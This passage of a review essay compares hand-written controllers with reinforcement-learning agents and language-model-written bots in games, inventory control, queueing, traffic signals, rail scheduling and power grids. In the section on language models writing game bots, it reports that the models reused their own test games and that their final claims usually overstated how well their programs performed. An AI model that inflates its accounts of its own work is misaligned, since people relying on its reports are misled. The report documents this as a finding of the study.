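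Neither study includes AutoAscend in its main comparisons, and progression can't be converted into the median score that decided the 2021 competition, so it is unclear whether the newest language models play better than AutoAscend. None of these models is reported to have won the game.

### Strategy games

In real-time strategy games, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy each other. microRTS is a small research version in which a program has a tenth of a second per move. Scripts won most of the first five annual microRTS competitions. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first learned agent to win.

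RAISocketAI needed seven networks and the equivalent of 70 days of computing on one graphics card. After training against itself, it won 91 per cent of games against a standard set of bots but only 20 per cent against CoacAI, the script that had won in 2020. Driving planners trained among their own copies showed the same weakness. Goodfriend then trained RAISocketAI against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner, until it beat each about 90 per cent of the time. It also needed separate training for particular maps, which raised its win rate on one of them from below 10 per cent to above 90.

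RAISocketAI won the competition with 72 per cent of its games, the most of any entry, but two reference players that weren't eligible for the prize did better. Mayari won 82 per cent, and 2L, a set of programs generated by an automatic search, won 76. RAISocketAI beat both head to head but lost to other opponents more often than they did. Goodfriend suspects that slow competition computers were the cause, because the losses were concentrated in a few batches of games. RAISocketAI never beat Mayari on the largest map.

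A scripted bot called TMA won the following year. For 2025, the MicroRTS AI competition announced a classic track for traditional techniques and an informal track that gives newer methods more time. The 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition still uses scripts as baselines, testing language models against six existing bots, including CoacAI.

Justesen and Risi (2017) wrote in *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* that the best hand-crafted strategies were still the state of the art in StarCraft, a far more complex commercial game. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) introduced LastOrder, a bot that learned its high-level decisions. It won 83 per cent of 8,000 games against the 28 bots from the 2017 competition, but it had trained against those same bots. In the 2018 competition, which included new and stronger opponents,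 it came 11th of 25. Some rivals also learned from game to game during that competition, which they could not do in the earlier test.

Learned agents can master StarCraft with enough resources. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the sequel, StarCraft II, after imitating strong human players and then practising against a league of other agents. According to Goodfriend, its training took 44 days on 3,072 specialised processor cores and about 50,000 ordinary ones. Few entrants to a bot competition have access to that much computing power. He reports that rule-based programs won three of four similar contests on the Kaggle platform since 2020, and RL won the other.

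### A small map where learning wins clearly

The best case for learned agents comes from a single 16×16 microRTS map. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reported a PPO agent that won 91 per cent of its games there against competition bots, although it always started from the same corner. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger agents on the same map. One was an ordinary PPO policy. The other learned to follow commands such as "grow the economy" or "build ranged units", which a second program chose. Both agents had the same amount of training. The table shows the share of decided games that each agent won.

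| Opponent | Kind | Ordinary PPO | PPO with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI (2023 winner) | RL | 1% | 34% |
| agent_sota | RL | 61% | 93% |
| TMA (2024 winner) | scripted | 100% | 95% |
| ObiBotKenobi | scripted | 55% | 97% |
| Mayari (2021 winner) | scripted | 100% | 98% |
| CoacAI (2020 winner) | scripted | 98% | 100% |
| Six weaker bots | scripted or search | 96–100% | 96–100% |

The agent with commands won at least 95 per cent of decided games against each of the ten opponents that were not RL agents. Five of those opponents were not used in its training, so it hadn't merely memorised how to beat those five. The only opponent that beat it more often than not was also a learned agent.

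The conditions favoured the learned agents. Both had trained on this map, whereas the scripts have to play on any map and nobody retuned them for this one. But a bot that loses 95 games in 100 would need a very large improvement from tuning to catch up. Leenders and colleagues trained each agent only once, so another run might do worse. One fixed set of commands per opponent worked about as well as choosing commands during the game.

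Unlike NetHack, this map had the same layout every time, and its games were short. A training agent could also win often enough to learn what winning requires, first against weak scripts and then against stronger ones. In NetHack the dungeon is new in every game, and even the best bot never won, so agents had no bot victories to learn from.

microRTS itself provides some evidence that length matters. Games on its largest map last about 3,500 steps, compared with around 925 on the next largest. Goodfriend later trained a new agent by copying Mayari and then practising with RL. On the largest map, the copy beat Mayari in 40 per cent of games before the RL practice and 5 per cent afterwards. That agent used a bigger network than the competition's time limit would have allowed, so a lack of computing time during play doesn't explain the failure. The larger map is also more complicated, however,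 and the test can't separate that from the length of the games.

### Pokémon battles and speedruns

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with scripted, RL and language-model players. In its battling track, two players choose moves at the same time without seeing each other's full team, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. Simple scripts do badly here. An earlier system, PokéChamp (2025), which combines a language model with a search over future moves, beat the most advanced heuristic bot in 84 per cent of battles.

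FoulPlay, a stronger hand-built method, won one of the two finals in the 2025 competition, played under the rules of the newest generation of games. It also searches through possible future moves but uses no language model. An RL agent won the other final, played under the oldest rules, where FoulPlay qualified only eighth. As with PDM-Closed in driving, simulating the options before choosing one made a hand-built controller much more competitive.

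Teams that extended the organisers' RL agents took 13 of the 16 places in the finals, partly because the organisers had made some of their trained agents public. But the organisers kept several of the strongest agents private until the competition ended, so a team still had to improve on the public ones to reach the top.

The other track is a race to the first major opponent in *Pokémon Emerald*. The game keeps running while a player decides, so a player loses time by thinking slowly.

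| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Heatz (scripts by a language model, then imitation and RL) | 40 min |
| Average human | 82 min |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 89 min |

Heatz had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained networks to copy the scripts and used RL to make the networks faster. A pure RL entry finished second. Karten and colleagues conclude that the language model supplied a useful starting point and RL refined it, but the original scripts weren't run in the published race, so we can't tell how much time the networks saved. Another team needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but finished fifth because its language model took longer to choose each one.

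### Bots written by language models

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, September 2026) tested whether a language model can write the whole bot. Each model received a description of a game, a basic interface for playing it, and an empty file. It could write code, play test games and revise the program with no time limit. The program then played unseen games without further calls to the model.

In one session, a StarCraft II program won a test game but used almost all the time allowed. The model reran the game with extra logging and found that the program had no record of where any enemy buildings were when its army tried to attack. The model added a systematic map search, and the program won the same game in a third of the time. The finished version won 14 of its 16 test games.

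The first game in the suite is a dungeon crawler that Huang and Xiao wrote and never published, so it could not have been in the models' training data. The opponents in the other two games are the built-in computer players of StarCraft II and of a free version of Civilization. StarCraft II's strongest built-in players cheat, with advantages that include double income and a view of the whole map (*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, 2021). The table gives the average share of test games won by programs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

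| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon crawler | 85% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, strongest fair level | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating level | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent, normal level | 5% | 100% |

These are large gains between two generations of models, but the opponents are weak by competition standards. The tests included no competition bots or learned agents such as AlphaStar, so they don't show that programs written this way can beat trained networks. Huang and Xiao also didn't test the programs on NetHack.

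The results also vary from session to session. Against the strongest cheating level, three programs from GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. A GPT-5.6 session of about 190 hours on Civilization produced a program that lost all 16 games, while two other sessions with the same model and settings produced programs that won 12 and 16. Because the process that writes these bots is random, one program is as weak a sample as one trained network.

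The models often tuned and tested their programs on the same games. In 65 of 91 dungeon-crawler sessions that ended naturally, the last round of tests included only games the model had already used, and the models' final claims usually overstated how well their programs performed. Huang and Xiao paused sessions with Claude Fable 5 and continued each one twice, once with the old test games and once with fresh ones. Fresh games led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, by 12 percentage points on average. Two other models showed no clear benefit, in one case probably because the programs were already close to perfect.

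### Scripted in form, learned in origin

Such a program has features of both scripted bots and learned agents. It is ordinary code with no trained network, but no person wrote its rules, and much of its skill came from trial and error. On the dungeon crawler, models that had to write the program in one attempt, without playing, averaged at most 27 per cent, and access to the game added 10 to 78 points.

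The best label for the program depends on what the comparison is for. An engineer who has to inspect a controller before using it can treat the program as a script, because its rules are readable and don't change while it runs, although thousands of lines of code may be hard to check. A researcher testing whether human design can match machine learning shouldn't count the program as a win for human design.

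To compare a scripted program with a learned agent on equal terms, researchers should count the program's test games as its tuning budget and use separate sessions in place of random seeds. They should also test the program against opponents it wasn't written for. The best program GPT-6 Astra wrote for StarCraft II's strongest cheating level won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, but the programs it wrote for the strongest fair level won at most one game in six against the strongest cheating level.

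The common excuse that nobody had time to write a better baseline is also weaker now that models can write programs cheaply. A dungeon-crawler session with GPT-6 Astra took about an hour or less and cost roughly 15 dollars. If a simulator is as fast as that game, a team that trains an agent for days can afford to have a model write and tune several scripts for comparison.

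## Inventory, traffic, rail and power-grid control

For a few problems in operations research, the mathematics of running shops, factories and networks, mathematicians have proved that a short rule is the best possible. For others, they can compute the lowest achievable cost and measure how far above it each controller ends up. In NetHack, by contrast, nobody knows how well a perfect player would score, so researchers can only tell which of two controllers is better. Many operations research rules also have only one to three adjustable numbers, so tuning them takes seconds or minutes. Learned agents therefore face well-tuned rules and, in some cases, a known optimum. The field also covers services that people depend on, where a failure can mean an empty shelf, a blocked railway line or a blackout.

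### A rule with one number to tune

Suppose a shop orders a product every week and each order arrives three weeks later. Weekly demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. Today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, four weeks from now. Demand over those four weeks is normally distributed with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40. Each unit left over at the end of a week costs 1 to hold, and each unit short costs 9.

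The base-stock rule has a single parameter, a target $S$. Every week the shop adds up its stock and the orders on their way, subtracts what it owes to waiting customers, and orders enough to bring the total back to $S$. With holding cost $h$, shortage cost $b$ and four-week demand $D$, the best target satisfies

$$P(D \le S) = \frac{b}{b+h} = \frac{9}{10},$$

which gives $S = 400 + 1.28 \times 40 \approx 451$ and an average cost of 70 a week. A shop that sets the target at average demand, 400, runs short half the time and pays 160.

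A learned agent that costs 80 is 50 per cent cheaper than the rule with $S = 400$ and 14 per cent more expensive than the rule with $S = 451$. In the earlier decomposition, the tuning gap is 90 and the agent's own contribution is −10. A target that beats the agent would be easy to find, because every $S$ between about 432 and 475 costs less than 80, and a search in steps of 40 units can't miss a range that wide.

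The base-stock rule is optimal here if customers wait for late goods. Every unit of demand then reduces the shop's total by one, whether or not the shelf is empty, and the total is all the shop needs to know. If customers leave when the shelf is empty, their demand doesn't reduce the total. The best order then also depends on when each outstanding delivery will arrive, which the total doesn't show, so the rule is no longer optimal and a learned agent has room to improve on it.

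### When customers don't wait

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2022) measured how much of that room for improvement an agent could use. The study trained agents with A3C, an RL algorithm that runs several learners in parallel. The first six tests were lost-sales problems small enough to solve exactly.

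| Controller | Average cost above the optimum | Range over six problems |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead rule, two periods | 0.8% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Capped base-stock | 0.9% | 0.2–1.5% |
| A3C | 4.0% | 3.0–6.7% |
| Look-ahead rule, one period | 4.6% | 2.1–7.0% |
| Base-stock | 6.5% | 3.8–9.9% |
| Same order every period | 37% | 11–69% |

A3C beat the ordinary base-stock rule on five of the six problems but lost on all six to the capped version, which only adds an upper limit to each order. A paper with base-stock as its sole baseline could have reported a win for learning even with that baseline well tuned, because the choice of rule mattered more here than its settings.

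The agent lost despite extensive tuning. Gijsbrechts and colleagues tried about 250 combinations of settings for each problem, and each trial took about 24 hours of processor time. They tuned the simple rules in seconds or minutes.

With much longer delivery times, A3C beat all three simple rules. The reason was that products come in whole units. Demand averaged five units a period, so always ordering five led to large stocks and always ordering four lost a fifth of the sales. A3C had learned to alternate between the two. The researchers then wrote a rule that picks four or five at random, and once they had searched for the best probability, the rule matched the agent. I think finding out what a script is missing is a good use of a learned agent.

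In a second set of problems, the shop could also buy from a faster, more expensive supplier. A3C came within 2 per cent of the optimum every time, but a rule with a target for each supplier and a cap on orders from the slower one always came closer. A3C's largest gains, of about 9 and 12 per cent, were on a warehouse serving ten retailers. Nobody can compute the optimum for that problem, and the only baseline was a pair of fixed base-stock targets. The agent worked by adjusting such targets from week to week, so its gains came from changing the targets, not from discarding the rule.

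### Missing deliveries and changing demand

These tests gave every controller a known, stable pattern of demand. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces InventoryBench, a benchmark in which demand may jump, drift or vary with the seasons. It has 1,320 problems, some synthetic and some based on H&M clothing sales. In a third of the problems, delivery times are unpredictable and about three in ten orders never arrive. The score is profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it served every customer and had no stock left over.

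The scripted baseline was a capped base-stock rule that estimates demand from all past sales and assumes deliveries arrive as promised. The language model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model.

| Controller | Overall score | Score when orders can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capped base-stock rule | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | 0.501 | 0.218 |
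| Rule recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The model's lead over the rule comes entirely from the problems with missing orders. On the rest, the rule averaged 0.59 and the model about 0.57. The model also responded surprisingly little to costs. When the cost of a missed sale rose from 1 to 19 times the holding cost, the share of periods in which the model had stock left over rose only from 74 to 76 per cent, while the rule's share rose from 47 to 60 per cent.

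Baek and colleagues conclude that rules and language models complement each other. But their rule could not detect a lost order or a change in demand, and they acknowledge that an engineer could add such checks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so a few months later at the retailer JD.com, in *SabreAgent*. Their hand-designed controller scored 0.618 without a language model, well above the best published score, the 0.538 in the table.

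Part of the improvement on missing orders comes from simple arithmetic that shows whether an order was lost. Suppose 50 units are in transit, the shop orders 20 more, and nothing arrives that week. If the total in transit is 70 the next week, the order went through, and if it is still 50, the order was lost. The controller uses these observations to estimate how often orders go through, then simulates several ordering rules and picks the settings that do best. It also combines nine simple forecasts and gives more weight to whichever has predicted recent sales best.

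The reported gain from adding a language model to the rule was 0.093, smaller than the 0.173 gained from better engineering without one. Liu and colleagues achieved the larger gain by writing new logic, not just changing settings, and their controller is far longer than a base-stock formula. They disclose that they chose the form of one adjustment after seeing where the benchmark results looked wrong. This may have raised their score a little, but hardly enough to change the ranking. The published entries that consulted a language model all used small, fast ones from 2025, so a current frontier model might do better.

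Language models helped the JD.com team before the controller went into use. One model read product descriptions such as "winter coat" and drew a seasonal sales curve for each product. It also proposed changes to the ordering rule, of which one in 52 reached the final version. Together these contributions raised the score from 0.618 to 0.631. When the same model adjusted the finished controller's orders each week on a sample of 124 problems, results were slightly better for real products with unreliable deliveries and worse for real products with long, fixed delivery times.

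### What each controller knows about demand

Comparisons can also be unequal when some controllers have better information for forecasting. In *gym-invmgmt*, Barati and Hu (2026) tested about 30 controllers on 22 scenarios in which factories, distributors and a shop must coordinate. They ran many controllers in two versions, one that used only past sales and one that also received information about the demand process, such as its current average. The table gives profit as a percentage of what a planner with perfect foresight would earn.

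| Controller | Past sales only | With demand information |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | 66 | 95 |
| PPO with a transformer network | – | 75 |
| Base-stock rule plus learned correction | 58 | 73 |
| Base-stock rule for a supply chain | 58 | 72 |
| Reorder rule: below $s$, order up to $S$ | 61 | 71 |
| SAC | 60 | 40 |

PPO leads the best simple rule that doesn't use demand information by 14 points, and the best one that uses it by about 3. The smaller lead is slight compared with the variation between scenarios, and Barati and Hu trained many of the learned controllers only once for each supply network.

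Which method did better also depended on the type of demand, which the average does not show. With steady demand, the informed supply-chain rule earned 88 per cent of the perfect-foresight profit and PPO earned 74 per cent. When demand had trends, seasons and shocks, PPO earned 77 per cent and the rule 67 per cent. The rules compute their targets from textbook formulas, so a direct search for the most profitable targets might have narrowed that gap. PPO used one network for all these conditions, and a network trained only on steady demand might have beaten the rule there.

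Stochastic programming, which clearly performed best, works much like the model predictive control used for drones, but it plans for many sampled futures at once and picks the orders with the best average result. It took 7.7 seconds for a 30-period run, compared with 0.2 seconds for PPO. The difference hardly matters for a single supply chain that orders once a day, but it might for a retailer with a million stock decisions to make.

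### A neural network that sets the target

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL system that orders stock for Alibaba's online shop Tmall. Since October 2025 at the latest, it has handled all of the more than a million combinations of product and warehouse that Tmall controls. The system is a hybrid of a neural network and the old scripted rule. The network sets a base-stock target from 190 facts about the product, such as forecasts, promotions and delivery times. The rule, a fixed formula, then subtracts the stock already held or on its way to get the order.

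In tests on past sales, the same RL algorithm without the formula or any other built-in structure left products out of stock on an extra 10 per cent of days and held each unit about six days longer. Each version had ten tuning trials, and each trial took about a day. The structure doesn't limit what the network can express. It helps mainly because the network no longer has to learn that a full warehouse needs fewer deliveries.

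| Comparison | Change in time each unit is held | Change in stockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 10% of imported products, July 2024 | −9.5 days | −0.83% |
| Rollout, imported products, April 2025 | −1 day | no clear difference |
| Rollout, domestic products, April 2025 | −2 days | no clear difference |

The pilot's figure is probably inflated, because Alibaba chose products that were doing badly, and such products tend to recover somewhat under any controller. I would put more trust in the rollout's figures of one and two days, because the rollout covered nearly everything and the researchers compared it with a simulation of the previous system under that month's actual delivery times.

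*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2026 review, describes this as a gain over "an already-tuned incumbent". That description fits the imported products better than the domestic ones. Xie and colleagues say the previous domestic system used a more naive search to save computing time, and they attribute part of the larger domestic gain to this. Some of the old systems already used RL, so they weren't all scripted. Holding one day's less stock at the same service level is still worth a lot of money at this scale, and one network now replaces separate models for different product groups.

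### Queues at several machines

In a queueing problem, jobs wait for machines and the controller decides which job each machine takes next. The $c\mu$ rule multiplies the cost $c$ of keeping a job waiting by the rate $\mu$ at which the machine can finish such jobs, and serves the highest product first. A job that costs 3 an hour to keep waiting and takes half an hour to finish scores 6, so it goes ahead of one that costs 4 and takes an hour. MaxWeight also multiplies this product by the length of the queue. Once the costs and rates are known, neither rule has a setting to tune, such as the processor target in Zhang and colleagues' cloud benchmark. The $c\mu$ rule is optimal under standard assumptions for a single machine with steady costs, but not necessarily in a network where jobs move between machines.

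*QGym* (2024) compares simple scripted rules with PPO on networks where jobs return to the same machines several times, as in a chip factory. Lower numbers mean less waiting.

| Network size | $c\mu$ | MaxWeight | Best of four rules | Plain PPO | Adapted PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 9,040 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 18,200 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 34.1 | 27.6 | 17,700 | 29.9 |
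| 5 | 44.8 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 25,800 | 38.0 |
| 6 | 54.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 40,200 | 46.8 |
| 7 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 68.0 | 57,800 | 55.5 |
| 8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 47,900 | 63.2 |

Plain PPO failed completely. The adapted version has one scripted restriction, that a machine can't stand idle while there is work it could do. It beat the best rule on five of the seven networks, by 6 to 18 per cent, and lost clearly on only one. This is a real success for learning in a fairly demanding comparison, because the "best of four" column uses the rule that turned out best on each network. On the smallest network, comparing only with $c\mu$ would have shown a gain of 47 per cent, while the gain over the best rule was 18 per cent.

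The earlier *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also adapted PPO to queues and reported that it could consistently beat the best known rules. *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) still uses $c\mu$ and MaxWeight as baselines, alongside the adapted PPO. It reports that a third rule, back-pressure, is proven to handle as much work as any controller could, but performs worse than $c\mu$ and MaxWeight on several networks. The proof covers how much work gets through, not how long work waits, which is what the score measures. A scripted controller with an optimality proof can therefore still be a weak baseline if the benchmark measures something else.

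### Traffic signals

Max-pressure control applies the back-pressure idea to road junctions. It gives the green light to the traffic with the highest pressure, which is the number of cars waiting minus the number already queueing on the road they would enter. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north but the road ahead holds 10, while 8 are waiting to go east and the road ahead holds 1. The pressures are 2 and 7, so the eastbound cars get the green light although their queue is shorter. In an idealised network where junctions lose no time when the lights change, this rule keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any controller could.

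Fixed timing ignores the current queues and repeats the same cycle. Setting it well takes only a traffic count. Webster's formula, a standard method from the 1950s, gives the cycle length as

$$C = \frac{1.5\,L + 5}{1 - Y},$$

where $L$ is the time lost to light changes in each cycle and $Y$ is the share of the junction's capacity that the traffic needs. With 10 seconds lost and $Y = 0.6$, the cycle should last 50 seconds, and at $Y = 0.8$ it should last 100. A plan tuned for quiet traffic would be badly wrong at rush hour.

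*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) states that learned controllers had not yet surpassed max-pressure. In the simulator study *LightSim* (2026), they did so at a single junction. After 100,000 training steps, both PPO and DQN reduced the average delay to zero, compared with 0.67 seconds for fixed timing and 1.09 seconds for max-pressure. DQN also performed best at every traffic level tested, and its lead grew with congestion.

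The delays in the first test are so short that they provide little evidence about performance in a busy city. The test also suits max-pressure poorly, because the rule's main advantage is that it avoids sending cars into a road that is already full. Its minimum green time was five seconds, so it could change the lights often and lose time at each change. Max-pressure did worse than a fixed cycle, which suggests that a longer minimum might have suited this junction better.

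The learned controllers also benefited from the rule's central idea. *LightSim* compared reward functions and found that an agent rewarded for low pressure ended with queues about a third shorter, on the paper's queue measure, than one rewarded directly for short queues. Alibaba's network also learned better with an idea from the old rule built in.

Researchers set the scripted signals more carefully in some papers than in others. *Network-wide traffic signal control optimization using a multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2021) used Webster's method for fixed timing and left max-pressure at its original setting, while testing several settings for the competing RL algorithms. *Lyapunov Function Consistent Adaptive Network Signal Control with Back Pressure* (2022) used dedicated software to optimise its fixed timing, including the offsets that let cars meet a run of green lights. Max-pressure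 has also been developed further since 2013. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) cites versions that allow for the time lost in switching, give priority to buses, or limit how much traffic enters a crowded district. Beating the 2013 version therefore doesn't show that a new agent would beat the later ones.

### Trains that cannot reverse

The Flatland challenge, which the Swiss, German and French railways sponsored in 2020, accepted both learned and hand-written controllers. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as getting trains on a simulated rail network to their stations as quickly as possible. The trains break down at random for 20 to 50 time steps. They can't reverse, so if two meet head-on, both are stuck for the rest of the run and block the line for the trains behind them.

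A hand-written planner won, and the best submissions came from the operations research category. The winner combined several algorithms for multi-agent path finding, which search for routes that keep the trains from meeting. It was a much larger program than a base-stock rule and built on decades of work on such searches. It was allowed ten minutes of planning before each run and ten seconds per time step after that.

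The problem suits a planner. The track layout and the position of every train are known exactly, so a program can check a timetable for conflicts before any train moves, and it needs to replan only when there are breakdowns. A learned policy has to learn from experience to avoid every fatal conflict between trains, and most of that experience is useless for learning because there is no real choice to make while a train is on plain track. The leading RL teams removed the steps without real choices from the problem. They also used scripted limits on how many trains could be out at once, so their entries were partly hybrids.

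Attempts at reward design for Flatland failed in a familiar way, with trains learning never to leave the depot if the penalty for deadlocks was too high. Staying in the depot avoids deadlocks but earns nothing under Flatland's scoring, because a train that never arrives counts the same as one that is stuck for the whole run.

The overall score summed an entry's results on all the steadily larger networks it could finish in eight hours. It therefore rewarded both fast computation and good timetables, and the winner's lead doesn't show how much each contributed. The result is also six years old, and RL methods for large groups of agents have had much more computing power since.

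### Keeping a power grid running

Power-grid control has no short rule backed by a proof. When a transmission line carries too much current, an operator can change the output of power stations, which costs money, or reconnect the equipment at a substation so that the power takes another route, which is almost free. The second option is hard to optimise because a substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 55 possible rearrangements, and a large one has over 65,000. Human operators rely mostly on arrangements that have worked before.

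*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turns power-grid control into a benchmark of 39 tasks, developed with the help of grid operators from France, Germany and Britain. It runs on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French operator RTE. A controller has to keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, through planned maintenance and, on some grids, sudden line failures. A run ends in collapse if demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off.

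The simplest scripted controller does nothing. This is a stronger baseline for a power grid than for driving, because a healthy grid needs no intervention for most of the month and a needless switch can cause trouble. The benchmark provides two rules based on what operators do, and researchers can build them into any RL algorithm's training. One leaves the grid alone, and the other restores it towards its normal layout, for instance by reconnecting a line after a fault. Marchesini and colleagues found that adding such rules drastically improved every RL algorithm they tested and reduced the training needed.

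As with safety filters, running the two rules without a network would show how much of an agent's survival record is due to the script. To make the tasks manageable, the researchers used 72 hours of computing to rank the possible switching actions by how long the grid survived after them, and the easiest version of the smallest grid keeps only the best 50. A stronger script could wait until a line is overloaded, try each of those 50 in a simulator, and carry out the one that relieves the line most. On the largest grids it wouldn't have time to try every action, so a trained network that picks a good action directly might have an advantage there.

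The choice of safety measure also matters. The ranking uses the survival rate, which is the share of the planned time for which the grid stays up, and the agents' reward also grows with every step survived. Controllers with the same survival rate can have very different numbers of blackouts. Over 20 months, a controller that kept the grid running for 19 and lost it at the very start of the other would have a survival rate of 95 per cent and one blackout. A controller that lost the grid after 28.5 days of every 30-day month would have the same survival rate but 20 blackouts.
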